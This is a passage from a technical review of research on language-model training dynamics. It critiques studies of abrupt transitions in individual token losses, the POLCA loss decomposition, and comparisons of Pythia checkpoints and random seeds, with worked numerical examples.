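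Hong and Hong acknowledge that other decoding methods might shift the apparent transition, though they expect the reorganisation itself to remain. They did not test this, but it could be tested without further training by generating text from the saved checkpoints at several temperatures. If the change occurred at the same point in training and was equally steep at every temperature, it would be hard to attribute to always choosing the most likely token.

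### The peak in wrong words

The claim that the model got worse before it got better rests mainly on the peak in distinct incorrect words. Hong and Hong write that the model made more errors at the transition than in the preceding 100 epochs. But they counted distinct incorrect words, not the total number of incorrect words, and one can rise while the other falls.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sample at step 150 contains 9,000 incorrect words drawn from 500 distinct fragments, and a sample at step 250 contains 7,000 drawn from 2,000. There are fewer errors in the second sample, but four times as many distinct ones. This is likely when a model starts to write longer words, because they can be misspelled in more ways. There are 676 possible strings of two lower-case letters, but 17,576 of three. As the model's spelling improves further, both the errors and their distinct forms become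 rarer. Two gradual trends, towards longer words and towards fewer mistakes, are therefore enough to produce a peak in the number of distinct errors.

Gradual improvement in predicting single characters could also explain the rise in the average length of correct words. The model must get more characters right in a row to produce a long word, so this improvement increases the number of long correct words by a larger proportion than the number of short ones. The steepness of the rise would depend on how fast character prediction improved, which the paper does not measure.

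Without evidence that the total number of errors rose, the comparison with a barrier has little support. Even a real temporary increase would not be enough to identify a first-order transition, which physicists recognise by signs such as two coexisting phases and a dependence on the direction of change. Hong and Hong leave it to future work to determine the type of transition and test whether it sharpens in larger systems. They also suggest using these temporary setbacks as early warnings of new abilities.

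### The missing loss curve and the replies to critics

Whether the transition was hidden depends on the loss, which the paper doesn't plot. Hong and Hong say that the training and validation losses were smooth and that the transition came well before either had levelled off, so the model was still improving quickly at predicting characters when its words improved. They claim that the falling curve had no visible kink, but readers can't check this against the dispersion curves or the noise in the loss.

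The change in vocabulary is less surprising when the loss is falling than it would be if the loss were flat. A word counts only if every letter is right, so steady improvement on each letter can make the word count rise steeply, by the arithmetic that Schaeffer and colleagues describe. Hong and Hong reply to that critique that their measures are continuous, that several independent measures changed together, and that the changes appear on a linear step axis.

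The linear axis does rule out one source of artificial jumps, but the other two replies are weaker. Dispersion and KL divergence are continuous functions of the counts, but each count is a sum of yes-or-no labels, and a long word with one wrong letter gets the same label as gibberish. The measures are also not independent, because they all come from the same generated text and labels, and in the binomial model the share of correct words determines both the dispersion and the KL divergence.

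They also list other limitations. They tested one architecture on one small corpus, and a character-level model may behave differently from one that predicts words or word pieces. Their labels can misclassify valid words that don't occur in Shakespeare. They did not look inside the network, so they don't know whether attention or hidden representations changed at the same time. They used five seeds, more than many training studies use, and report that the pattern appeared in all five.

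The experiment provides reasonable evidence that a small model moves from fragments to short real words early in training, and that this change is clearer in its vocabulary than in its average loss. The evidence for an abrupt reorganisation is weaker and rests mainly on the brief return of dispersion to 1. Measuring the loss on the letter "u" after "yo" in real passages from Shakespeare at each checkpoint would show whether the model learned "you" suddenly, without any need to generate text. A sudden drop in this loss would mean that it did. If the loss instead fell gradually through 0.69, where "u" has a probability of one half, while the count of "you" jumped, the jump would come from the decoding.

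## Measurements of single tokens' losses during pretraining

A researcher can find out whether a model learned a particular continuation suddenly by recording its loss at one position in a fixed text at successive checkpoints. Several groups have done this for hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. They agree that the loss curves of single tokens look very different from the average curve, but disagree about whether the typical single-token curve is step-shaped.

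### Rises, falls and fluctuations

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a 124-million-parameter model five times, each time with a new seed and data order. They measured the loss on each of one million tokens of unseen text at 222 checkpoints. Many tokens' losses fell suddenly, and many also rose suddenly. To measure the rises, they added up all the increases in each token's smoothed loss curve. They then examined 269 tokens whose losses had risen a lot in total but which the finished model predicted very well. For 92 percent of these tokens, the loss had jumped by more than 2.5 bits, which cuts a token's probability to less than a fifth of its earlier value, and had later recovered.

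These patterns recurred across runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93 percent of other tokens. Part of that closeness arises because an easy token has a low loss in every run, regardless of when its drops occur. The total climb is better evidence of recurrence. Its correlation between runs was 0.79, and token frequency and five other simple features together explained only 27 percent of its variation. The time at which a token's loss had fallen halfway from chance level to its minimum had a correlation of 0.84 between runs, but token frequency alone explained 76 percent of its variation.

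The data order differed between runs, so a change that recurs at the same step cannot come from the examples the model had just processed. Chang and colleagues infer that models can learn some things only after learning others.

One token's loss can rise even as the model's predictions improve overall. The models' predictions most resembled simple word frequencies around step 1,000, and later resembled predictions from the previous one, two, three and four tokens, in that order. A common word in an unusual place would therefore have a low loss at the first stage and a higher one at the next. Such rises offset falls in other tokens' losses, which is the cancellation that Mircea and colleagues measured.

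In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) sorted tokens into four categories based on how their losses changed during training. They took a pretrained model with 1.1 billion parameters, trained it further on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and saved a checkpoint after every billion tokens. For each of about 320,000 test tokens, they fitted a straight line to the losses across the checkpoints and compared the line's values at the first and last checkpoints.

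| Category | Rule | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| High to low | The line falls by more than 0.2 | 26% |
| Low to high | The line rises by more than 0.2 | 12% |
| Stays low | The line changes by 0.2 or less, and the last loss is at or below the average | 51% |
| Stays high | The line changes by 0.2 or less, and the last loss is above the average | 11% |

About a quarter of the tokens therefore accounted for nearly all the lasting improvement, while the loss rose on one in eight. These shares come from a model that had already learned most of what it needed to predict the text, and they would be different early in a first training run. The category names are also imprecise, since a loss that falls from 9.0 to 8.7 counts as "high to low".

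A straight line fitted to a token's loss cannot show whether the loss changed abruptly. With 16 equally spaced checkpoints, a loss that falls by 2 nats in one jump halfway through training gets the same line as one that falls steadily by 2.8 nats. Lin and colleagues plotted some raw curves from the two stable categories, and many of these fluctuated throughout training.

### Tokens that need one skill and tokens that need several

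A token's loss would fall in a single step if predicting it depended on one thing that the model either has or has not learned. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory on that idea. They suppose that text prediction breaks down into separate skills, which they call *quanta*, and that a randomly chosen token needs skill $k$ with probability

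$$p_k\propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

A model learns the most useful skills first. If each skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it, then after $n$ skills the loss still to be removed is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to $1/p_k$, the model has learned about $S^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ skills after $S$ steps, so the remaining loss falls as

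$$S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}.$$

With $\alpha=0.4$, halving the remaining loss takes about 5.7 times as many skills and 11 times as many steps.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial mixture of 500 sparse-parity tasks, some common and some rare. Each task's loss stayed flat and then dropped at a different time from the others, while the total loss fell smoothly.

They also measured the losses of about 10 million tokens of real text in fully trained Pythia models of different sizes, and the pattern was less clear. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size. They call these tokens *monogenic*, after traits that depend on a single gene. The loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. They call these *polygenic* and suggest that predicting each one depends on several skills, which models learn at different sizes.

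That reading assumes separate skills exist. Michaud and colleagues say this is probably their riskiest assumption, and that it may be simpler to treat learning as smooth than to assume most tokens depend on many hidden steps. They also had only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be chance differences between models. Because they compared finished models, their results show how tokens differ but not how fast any token's loss changed during training.

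### A sigmoid for every token

Wang and colleagues made the strongest claim for steps. To each token's loss they fitted the curve

$$\ell_i(a)\approx \ell_i^{\text{post}}+\Delta_i\left[1-\sigma\big(\lambda_i(a-\tau_i)\big)\right],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $a$ is the training step, $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$ is the level after the drop, $\Delta_i$ is the size of the drop, $\tau_i$ is the learning time and $\lambda_i$ is the sharpness. $\Delta_i$ can be negative, in which case the curve describes a token whose loss rises.

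For example, suppose a token's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.6, so its loss falls from 3.00 to 0.51 and $\Delta=2.49$. If $\tau$ is 40,000 and $\lambda$ is 0.001 per step, half of the fall has occurred by step 40,000, 10% by about step 37,800, and 90% by about step 42,200.

The downward slope of this curve is a hump, which Wang and colleagues call the token's *learning pulse*:

$$-\frac{d\ell_i}{da}\approx\Delta_i\lambda_i\,c\,(1-c),$$

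where $c$, the value of the sigmoid $\sigma$ at step $a$, is the share of the fall completed by then. The hump is highest at the learning time, a larger $\lambda_i$ makes it narrower, and the area under it is $\Delta_i$.

They then separated the shape of the pulses from their timing. To estimate the typical pulse $g$, they shifted every pulse so that its centre was at zero, then averaged them. A histogram of the learning times gave $p(\tau)$, which they call the *learning-time spectrum*. Convolving the two, which means placing a copy of $g$ at every learning time and adding the copies, should reproduce the slope of the aggregate loss.

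In a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the rebuilt slope closely matched the measured one. The average pulse was about the same for tokens learned early and late. The spectrum roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and a long tail of ever fewer learned later. Wang and colleagues conclude that the loss curve's shape depends mainly on when tokens are learned.

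They repeated the analysis with two other quantities in place of training steps.

| Horizontal axis | Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1.5 billion | 300 billion | 1 main run and 2 extra |
| Amount of data | 290 million | 1 to 35 billion | 50 |
| Model size | about 400 million to 6 billion | 10 billion | 60 |

The abstract describes more than one hundred runs reaching 6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, but no single run reached both. The largest models trained on a thirtieth of that data. Only the first row gives direct evidence about transitions during training. In the other two rows, each point on a token's curve comes from a different run or a different model, so a drop shows that models with more resources predict the token well, but not how suddenly any of them learned to do so.

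On average, the model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages earliest and tokens from code last. It learned rare tokens later than common ones, which is consistent with the results of Chang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also measured how much preceding text the model needed to reach 90 percent of its full predictive performance on a token. The more context a token needed, the later the model learned it on average, and this trend continued beyond 256 tokens of context.

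### How much the sigmoid assumes

Fitting a sigmoid to a token's loss curve gives a single learning time, even if the loss fell in several separate drops. If a token's loss falls by 1 nat at step 20,000 and by another nat at step 80,000, in a run of 100,000 steps, a gradual sigmoid centred on step 50,000 fits the curve better by least squares than a steep one centred on either drop. The fitted learning time would then be step 50,000, when the loss was not changing. Such cases could be common if most tokens depend on several skills, as Michaud and colleagues suspect.

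Chang and colleagues had already avoided sigmoids for this reason. In earlier work, two of them had fitted sigmoids to the average curve over all occurrences of a word. The curve for a single occurrence can have both peaks and dips, so the group fitted a flexible curve made of 25 joined segments instead.

Wang and colleagues reject the idea that single tokens follow power laws on the basis of representative curves. Their fits would be more convincing if they had compared them with other shapes for each token and reported how often a sigmoid fits better than a power law. *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, using OLMo-2 models pretrained with several token budgets. The curves of single tokens in that study were varied and often noisy, with no obvious common form, but a power law approximated a substantial fraction of them well.

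The two studies agree that the average loss follows a smooth power law but that not every token's loss does. Their disagreement about single tokens may come partly from noise, since several shapes can fit the same noisy curve. The sigmoid also has four parameters, while a power law with a floor has three, so a fair comparison would test both on checkpoints left out of the fit.

The displayed examples are not enough to settle the question. The main figure shows a few representative tokens in three runs each, and their drops line up across the runs. The appendix has a larger set of 50 tokens, five from each tenth of the range of learning times. The rule used to pick them was fixed, but it selected tokens with a strong signal, which are the most likely to have a clear step. Wang and colleagues have released their code and the full curves of one million tokens, so other researchers can examine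 a random sample.

Judging by the paper's summary statistics, the typical drop seems to be a real but modest improvement. The median $\Delta$ is about 0.8 nats, which multiplies a token's probability by 2.3, for example from 0.20 to 0.45. At the median sharpness of 0.313, the middle 80 percent of the drop takes about 14 units of the horizontal axis. The paper does not give the unit, so we can't tell from this figure what share of the run a typical drop takes up.

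Matching the slope of the aggregate loss is a weak test of abruptness, as a short calculation shows. (It is an addition here and not part of the study.) Suppose every pulse is symmetric, with area $\Delta$ and standard deviation $s$. If the spectrum is smooth, the rebuilt slope is approximately

$$(p*g)(a)\approx\Delta\left[p(a)+\frac{s^2}{2}\,p''(a)\right].$$

The width of the pulse affects only the second term. For a spectrum proportional to $\tau^{-1.1}$, that term is about $1.2\,(s/a)^2$ times the first. At step 100,000, a pulse with a standard deviation of 20,000 steps would change the slope by only 5 percent. The loss of such a token would fall gradually, with the middle 80 percent of the drop lasting from about step 76,000 to step 124,000. Slow and fast drops therefore give almost the same loss curve if their centres are spread in the same way.

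The match does support the narrower claim that the size of a drop in a token's loss does not depend strongly on when the drop happens. If the losses of late-learned tokens fell by much more or much less than those of early-learned ones, the match would fail.

The pulses are also similar partly because of the method used. If Wang and colleagues computed the pulses from the fitted curves, as their definitions suggest, then every pulse is the same kind of hump and can differ only in height and width. The cosine similarity they use to compare pulses does not depend on height and is not very sensitive to width. Two such humps have a cosine similarity of 0.91 even when one is twice as wide as the other.

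A linear step axis can also make a gradual early decline look abrupt. For example, a loss might fall as one over the square root of the step number, from 4 nats at step 1,000 to 0.4 at step 100,000. It follows the same formula throughout, but half of the fall is over by step 3,300. On a linear axis this looks like a sharp drop followed by a plateau, and a sigmoid with an early learning time would fit it fairly well. Chang and colleagues fitted their curves against the logarithm of the step, where the same loss declines across the whole plot.

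### Robustness checks

In the study's appendix, Wang and colleagues tested whether the results depend on the kind of text by sorting the tokens into seven categories, including general web text, mathematics and code. The median drop in each category was within 5 percent of the overall median, and the median sharpness was within 16 percent. Code had the largest and sharpest drops, and English knowledge text had the smallest and broadest. The average pulse of every category had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the overall average.

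They also trained a much smaller model, with 19 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens, using four combinations of data and tokenizer. The rebuilt slope accounted for 95.5 to 98.8 percent of the variance in the measured slope. This extends the result to other data and tokenizers, though only for a very small model, and the test is the same one that doesn't distinguish slow drops from fast ones.

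The clearest evidence that single tokens' losses fall in steps comes from artificial data. Wang and colleagues trained a transformer on arithmetic expressions modulo 23 and scored it only on the final answer. The difficulty of an expression depended on its length, which ranged from 1 to 10. Most tokens' losses stayed near 3.1 nats, the loss from guessing evenly among 23 answers, then dropped within a limited stretch of training and stayed near zero, the level expected of a model that has mastered the rule. The losses dropped first for short expressions and last for long ones.

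Here the researchers controlled the difficulty of the data. When all expression lengths were equally common, the average loss fell almost in a straight line. They then made long expressions rarer, with frequency proportional to one over the length squared, and the same decomposition still reproduced how fast the loss fell. However, stepwise drops in loss are more likely with exact arithmetic, because each expression has one right answer and partial knowledge of the rule may be of little use. Ordinary text usually allows several continuations, and a model can gradually get better at estimating their probabilities.

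Even on this task, the pulses were not identical. After Wang and colleagues aligned the average pulses of tokens learned at different times, one common shape accounted for 86 percent of their variation, measured as the sum of squares, and two shapes accounted for 95 percent.

### Training on what the model is about to learn

If learning times are real properties of the data, a developer could use them to choose what a model trains on next. Wang and colleagues trained a reference model with 290 million parameters and estimated learning times for a billion randomly chosen tokens. They scored each text sample by the share of its tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more high-scoring samples and fewer low-scoring ones. Validation loss fell 11 percent faster than with the original mixture.

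The comparison covers one small model and one window of 1,800 steps, and the paper reports no repeats with other seeds. The method also requires a complete reference run first, so it saves time overall only if developers reuse the learning times in later runs.

A second experiment gave a similar gain without using any step-shaped curves. For each sample, Wang and colleagues fitted a power law to the average loss and extrapolated it to predict which samples would improve most next. Choosing data on that basis made a new model of the same size learn about 1.12 times as fast over 5 billion tokens. The gains therefore show that a reference run can help predict where the loss will fall next, but they are not evidence that the losses of single tokens fall in steps.

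On the artificial arithmetic task, the same group examined why such choices help. They resumed training from steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000, each time moving 10 percentage points of the training mixture from examples the reference run had learned long before that step to examples it had learned soon after. The model reached its target loss 2.3, 3.4 and 5.6 times as fast, respectively. Tokens were learned earlier than in the unmodified runs, but the height of their pulses, which reflects how sharply their loss drops, did not change consistently.

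The order of learning was fairly stable in these experiments. The ranks of 5,955 examples by learning time had a correlation of 0.87 across two training mixtures. The ranks agreed less closely for examples learned late, and Wang and colleagues treat a learning time from one run as only a rough guide to an example's place in the order.

### Splitting a token's loss by direction

Kangaslahti and colleagues' method, POLCA, divides a token's loss by the direction in which the weights move. If a polygenic token's loss curve is the sum of several drops, POLCA may be able to separate them. It assumes that learning a skill moves the weights in a characteristic direction.

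Kangaslahti and colleagues choose the directions using the curvature of the loss. At regular intervals during training, they compute the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. They then add the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, considering only directions perpendicular to those already chosen. In their addition experiment, this gave 50 directions over 10,000 steps. Along some sharply curved directions the weights only oscillate, so the researchers discard any direction along which the average loss did not fall over the whole run.

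To the first-order share of a token's loss change, the slope along a direction $b$ times the distance moved along $b$, they add the correction

$$\frac{\lambda_t(x,b)}{2}\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle^2,$$

where $\lambda_t(x,b)$ is the curvature of token $x$'s loss along $b$, and $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$ are the weights at two successive checkpoints. Suppose a token's loss along one direction is $(1-u)^2$ and training moves $u$ from 0 to 0.5. The slope at the start is −2, so the first-order share is −1. The curvature is 2, so the correction adds 0.25. The sum, −0.75, is exactly the change from 1 to 0.25. Computing the curvature separately for every token would cost too much, so Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate it from the curvature of the average loss.

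Adding these shares up from the start of training gives the token's *projected loss* along $b$. For each direction, they then drop every token whose projected loss rose, which removed nearly half of the tokens on average in the addition experiment. They group the remaining tokens by the similarity of their projected-loss curves, using HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves out outliers. They cluster each direction separately, so a token can belong to different groups along different directions.

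To date a breakthrough in a curve $f$, they find the step $t$ at which

$$\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

is largest, where $\Delta$ is now a fixed number of steps. This expression compares the change just after $t$ with the change just before it. A cluster has a *hidden breakthrough* if the average date for its tokens comes after the aggregate loss has levelled off.

This definition doesn't require a sudden change in loss. It sets no minimum size or steepness, and every curve, even a noisy one with no sudden change, has a step at which the expression is largest. As printed, the expression also has its maximum at the end of a drop instead of its start, because it is negative where the loss begins to fall and positive where the fall ends. This hardly matters for short drops, but a slow decline that started before the plateau could count as a breakthrough within it.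 A cluster counted by this rule is best read as one whose main bend comes late.

### Learning to carry

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried POLCA on a task where they knew the skills. They trained a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to add two three-digit numbers, and tracked the loss on 5,000 output digits. The skills were handling each position in the answer and carrying a one from the column to the right. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the positions fairly well, because the thousands, hundreds, tens and units digits have visibly different curves. It did not separate the digits that receive a carry from those that don't.

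The table gives homogeneity, the paper's term for the highest share of carries in any cluster, and the share of clusters with a hidden breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off.

| What they clustered | Highest share of carries | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact loss | 0.514 | 0% |
| Change in exact loss | 0.524 | 0% |
| Loss change along 50 single weights | 0.792 | 1.9% |
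| Loss change along random directions | 0.902 | 3.1% |
| Loss change along high-curvature directions, checkpoints shuffled | 0.856 | 30.4% |
| POLCA without the curvature term | 0.948 | 30.7% |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 35.5% |

If the digits are random, 45 percent of tens digits and 49.5 percent of hundreds digits receive a carry. The exact-loss cluster, at 51.4 percent, therefore has hardly a higher share of carries than a random sample of these digits. The best POLCA cluster consists almost entirely of carries and contains 74 percent of the relevant ones, not counting the stragglers.

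The comparison favours POLCA because exact loss gives only one clustering of the tokens, whereas POLCA gives one for every direction, and the table reports the best cluster from all of them. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the clustering settings for their performance on this task. Trying many directions can work well even without information about curvature, since random directions produced a cluster in which 90 percent of the digits received a carry. Splitting the loss by direction was clearly useful, but the experiment does not show that the model learned carrying along one special direction.

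The choice of directions matters much more for the hidden breakthroughs, whose share fell from 35.5 to 3.1 percent with random directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues suspect that most of POLCA's advantage here comes from how they construct the directions. About nine tenths of the 50 directions come from checkpoints after step 1,000, and each must be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so they are likely to pick up late movement. This helps find late changes, but it also means that the 35.5 percent figure depends on the method as well as the model and is not an estimate of how many breakthroughs training contains.

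Projected loss can also drop without any change in the model's predictions. If a token's loss falls by 1 nat along one direction and rises by 1 nat along another between the same two checkpoints, its actual loss stays the same. Some of the sudden changes that Kangaslahti and colleagues plotted were much less visible in the exact loss of the same tokens. A researcher would need a separate test, such as accuracy on sums with carries, to find out whether the model got better at carrying when the projected loss dropped.

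### English text and the cost of the method

For English, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on about 115 million tokens of Wikipedia, and followed 12,600 tokens. Nobody has a list of the skills involved, so they labelled the clusters by grammar. Software tagged each token and the three before it with their parts of speech. If one or two tags covered at least 70 percent of a cluster's tokens at any of these four positions, the cluster got a simple label, such as "tokens that follow a punctuation mark". The researchers then refined the labels by hand, using the ten examples nearest each cluster's centre.

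The average loss rose along 4 of the 30 directions, which were discarded. Of the remaining 26, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Its projected loss dropped suddenly, while the exact loss of the same tokens fell smoothly. Clustering the exact loss instead of the projected loss revealed sudden changes only very early in training, and it recovered only one fairly simple skill, finishing nouns that the tokenizer had split.

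These results are less conclusive than the addition results. The paper doesn't report how many hidden breakthroughs it found in English or compare its directions with random ones. It also doesn't report how often a random group of tokens would fit a simple label, which could be often, since punctuation and nouns are common. Labels based on parts of speech would miss skills such as recalling a fact. Repeating the experiment with another seed would show whether the same groups of tokens change together, and at the same point in training, as Chang and colleagues found for the losses of single tokens.

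POLCA also takes a lot of computation and memory. It needs a separate gradient for every token at every checkpoint. With 5,000 tokens and a checkpoint every 20 steps, the addition experiment required about 2.5 million gradients for a model of 9 million parameters. Finding the directions involves repeated calculations with the Hessian. In a model with 7 billion parameters, each direction consists of 7 billion numbers, which take up 28 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, so 50 directions would take up 1.4 terabytes.

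Kangaslahti and colleagues expect that directions that take less compute to find would work for larger models, with clusters almost as good. The results with random directions support this for finding carries, but not for finding late breakthroughs. Larger runs would probably also have fewer checkpoints, so the curves would show less detail. Most of the public Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and in the addition experiment the average loss had levelled off by step 1,000.

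## Comparing checkpoints and seeds of public language models

EleutherAI, a research organisation, released 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model, so anyone can compare a model's predictions at different steps without training one themselves. KL divergence suits such comparisons, but what it measures depends on the reference chosen. The divergence from a neighbouring checkpoint of the same run measures how fast the predictions are changing, while the divergence from the same step of a run with another seed measures how much they depend on chance. The predictions of two runs could change quickly but in the same way, so that the divergence is large between checkpoints and almost zero between seeds. The runs could also settle on different predictions, and the divergence would then be almost zero between checkpoints and large between seeds.

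### Neighbouring checkpoints

Arnold and colleagues take equally spaced checkpoints and, at each midpoint between neighboring ones, compare the average output distribution of the $L$ checkpoints before it with that of the $L$ checkpoints after it. A local maximum in the resulting score is a candidate transition.

The preferred score, the linear dissimilarity, measures how well an ideal classifier can tell which side a text came from when the text is generated by one of the $2L$ checkpoints, chosen at random. The score is twice the average probability that the classifier assigns to the correct side, minus one. It is 0 if the two sides are indistinguishable and 1 if they never produce the same text. For the two-token distributions (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), the average probability is 0.595 and the score is 0.19. The classifier needs no training, because its output can be computed from the models'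 own probabilities for each text.

Arnold and colleagues applied this to Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, generating ten tokens at a time. With $L=1$ and very short prompts such as "I", "?" and an empty string, the average score peaked near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. Each peak came from a single unusual checkpoint, where the output distribution changed severely before returning to nearly its earlier form. They confirmed this by comparing the checkpoints on either side.

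The following calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how a larger $L$ separates a single outlier from a permanent change. Suppose one checkpoint produces entirely different text from all the others, which are identical. The score is then $1/(2L-1)$ at every midpoint whose window includes that checkpoint. At $L=1$ this is 1, as high as for a permanent change, but at $L=6$ it is only 0.09 at all 12 such midpoints, while a permanent change still produces a peak of 1 at its midpoint.

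At $L=6$ the measured curves still had a peak near step 80,000, besides a large one at the start of training. The weights in one attention layer also changed quickly near step 80,000, and the weights in other layers did so near steps 20,000 and 40,000. Arnold and colleagues think the changes near 80,000 may be related but leave open whether the outliers are related to the weights. Some peaks also moved when they changed the prompt, so averaging a curve over prompts can hide changes that happen at different steps, as averaging over tokens can.

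A faulty file can also cause an outlier. Kishino and colleagues found that the weights of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model at step 116,000 are abnormally far from those at both neighbouring checkpoints. They suspect the checkpoint was not saved properly and left it out.

### A common scale for divergences

Arnold and colleagues' score says how distinguishable two sets of outputs are, which depends on how much text the models generate. Kishino and colleagues wanted a scale on which checkpoints, seeds and unrelated models could all be compared. They took 10,000 texts from the Pile, the collection on which Pythia was trained, with an average length of 972 bytes. For each model they recorded the log-probability of every text and subtracted the model's own average. If $q_{is}$ is the resulting value for model $i$ and text $s$, then

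$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,p_j)\approx\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}(q_{is}-q_{js})^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of texts. (They also subtract each text's average over all models, but this cancels in the difference.) Dividing by the average text length gives a result in bits per byte, which does not depend on the tokenizer.

Subtracting the model's average removes almost exactly what the loss curve shows, so the measure is well suited to finding changes that cancel out in the average loss. If training raised the log-probability of every text by 10 nats, the formula would give zero. If it raised half of them by 10 nats and lowered the other half by 10, the average loss would stay the same, but the formula would give 50 nats per text, or 0.074 bits per byte.

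| Comparison | KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, early in training but after warm-up | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Different seeds, end of training, 410 million parameters | about 0.1 |
| Different Pythia sizes, end of training | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| Before and after fine-tuning (median) | 0.40 |
| Randomly paired models of different types (median) | 2.2 |

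For comparison, Kishino and colleagues estimate the entropy of the texts at about 0.71 bits per byte. If a token averages four bytes, 0.1 bits per byte is about 0.28 nats per token. A thousand steps early in training can change a model about as much as changing the seed does by the end of training.

The fall in divergence from 0.05–0.1 to 0.01–0.05 is weak evidence that the predictions settle, because Pythia's learning rate also declines over the run, and smaller updates produce smaller divergences. Kishino and colleagues rely more on their finding that, late in training, the divergence grows only as a small power of the spacing between checkpoints, even though the weights keep drifting. The exponent ranged from 0.15 for the 410-million-parameter model to 0.33 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, so the larger model's predictions were less settled.

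Back-and-forth fluctuation could also produce such a small power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's predictions fluctuate around a slowly moving centre. The fluctuation adds 0.02 bits per byte to the divergence between any two checkpoints, and the drift of the centre adds 0.001 for every 1,000 steps between them. The divergence then rises from 0.021 at a spacing of 1,000 steps to 0.030 at 10,000, which looks like a power of about 0.15 even though the centre follows an ordinary random walk. If this explanation is right, most of the divergence between neighbouring checkpoints is movement that later steps undo. Averaging several checkpoints on each side, as Arnold and colleagues do, would remove much of it.

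While preparing the data, Kishino and colleagues ranked the texts by the largest change in log-probability between successive checkpoints and removed the top 300. At least one of these was a meaningless run of repeated symbols, but a text that a model suddenly learned to predict would also rank high. Removing such texts makes hidden transitions harder to find, so a search for transitions should start with the 300 removed texts.

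### Runs with different seeds

Comparing seeds requires several complete training runs, which few researchers can afford. *PolyPythias* (2025) supplied them by adding 45 pretraining runs to the Pythia suite, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the seeds at each size, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They define the *convergence* of the runs in a context $c$ as

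$$\mathrm{conv}(c)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid c)\big)\right],$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights of two runs with different seeds at the same step. Convergence is 0 when the runs agree perfectly and becomes more negative as they disagree. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over the contexts of 4,662 tokens of held-out text and found four phases.

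| Phase | Steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | hardly changes | nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | rises steeply | overall word frequencies |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | falls steeply | words increasingly based on context |
| Slow reconvergence | from 2,000 | rises slowly, except in the smallest models | words based on longer contexts |

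The loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the runs were getting closer to the real distribution of text while moving away from one another.

A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose that four tokens can come next, with true probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Two runs begin by giving each token a probability of 0.25, so their predictions are identical and each has an expected loss of 1.39 nats. Later one run predicts (0.55, 0.25, 0.1, 0.1) and the other (0.55, 0.1, 0.25, 0.1). Both have learned that the first token is likely, and both losses have fallen to 1.02 nats. But they now overestimate the probability of different tokens, and the KL divergence between them has risen from 0 to 0.14 nats.

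After step 256, agreement between the runs stayed fairly high on frequent tokens but fell sharply on rare ones, where it ended training lower than it had been before training began. The runs ended with higher agreement on function words such as "the" and "of" than on nouns, adjectives and verbs. They also agreed closely on tokens that were very easy for the finished model to predict. In the first two phases, agreement had varied little from one context to another, as one would expect of models that largely ignore context.

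Larger models reconverged faster after step 2,000. The smallest models hardly reconverged and ended about as far apart as they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues infer that a model may need a certain size to learn stable predictions. They found a similar pattern in a test where the models chose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The later phases also appeared in MultiBERT, a family of models trained to fill in missing words, but its released checkpoints skip from step 0 to step 20,000, so they cannot show the first convergence.

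The learning rate is a serious complication, as Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge. Pythia's learning rate rises linearly over the first 1,430 steps (the *warm-up*), and three of the four phases begin during that time. The sum of the learning rates roughly indicates how far the weights could have moved. The first 16 steps add up to less than a tenth of one step at the full rate, the first 256 to about 23 full steps, and the first 2,000 to about 1,285. The learning rate was therefore too low for much to change in the uniform phase.

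Fehlauer and colleagues reply that the three smallest models converged differently despite having the same learning rate, so warm-up cannot be the only cause. This addresses the differences between sizes, but not whether a longer or shorter warm-up would shift the boundaries. Training a few small models with different warm-up lengths would test that.

### Word frequencies, then longer contexts

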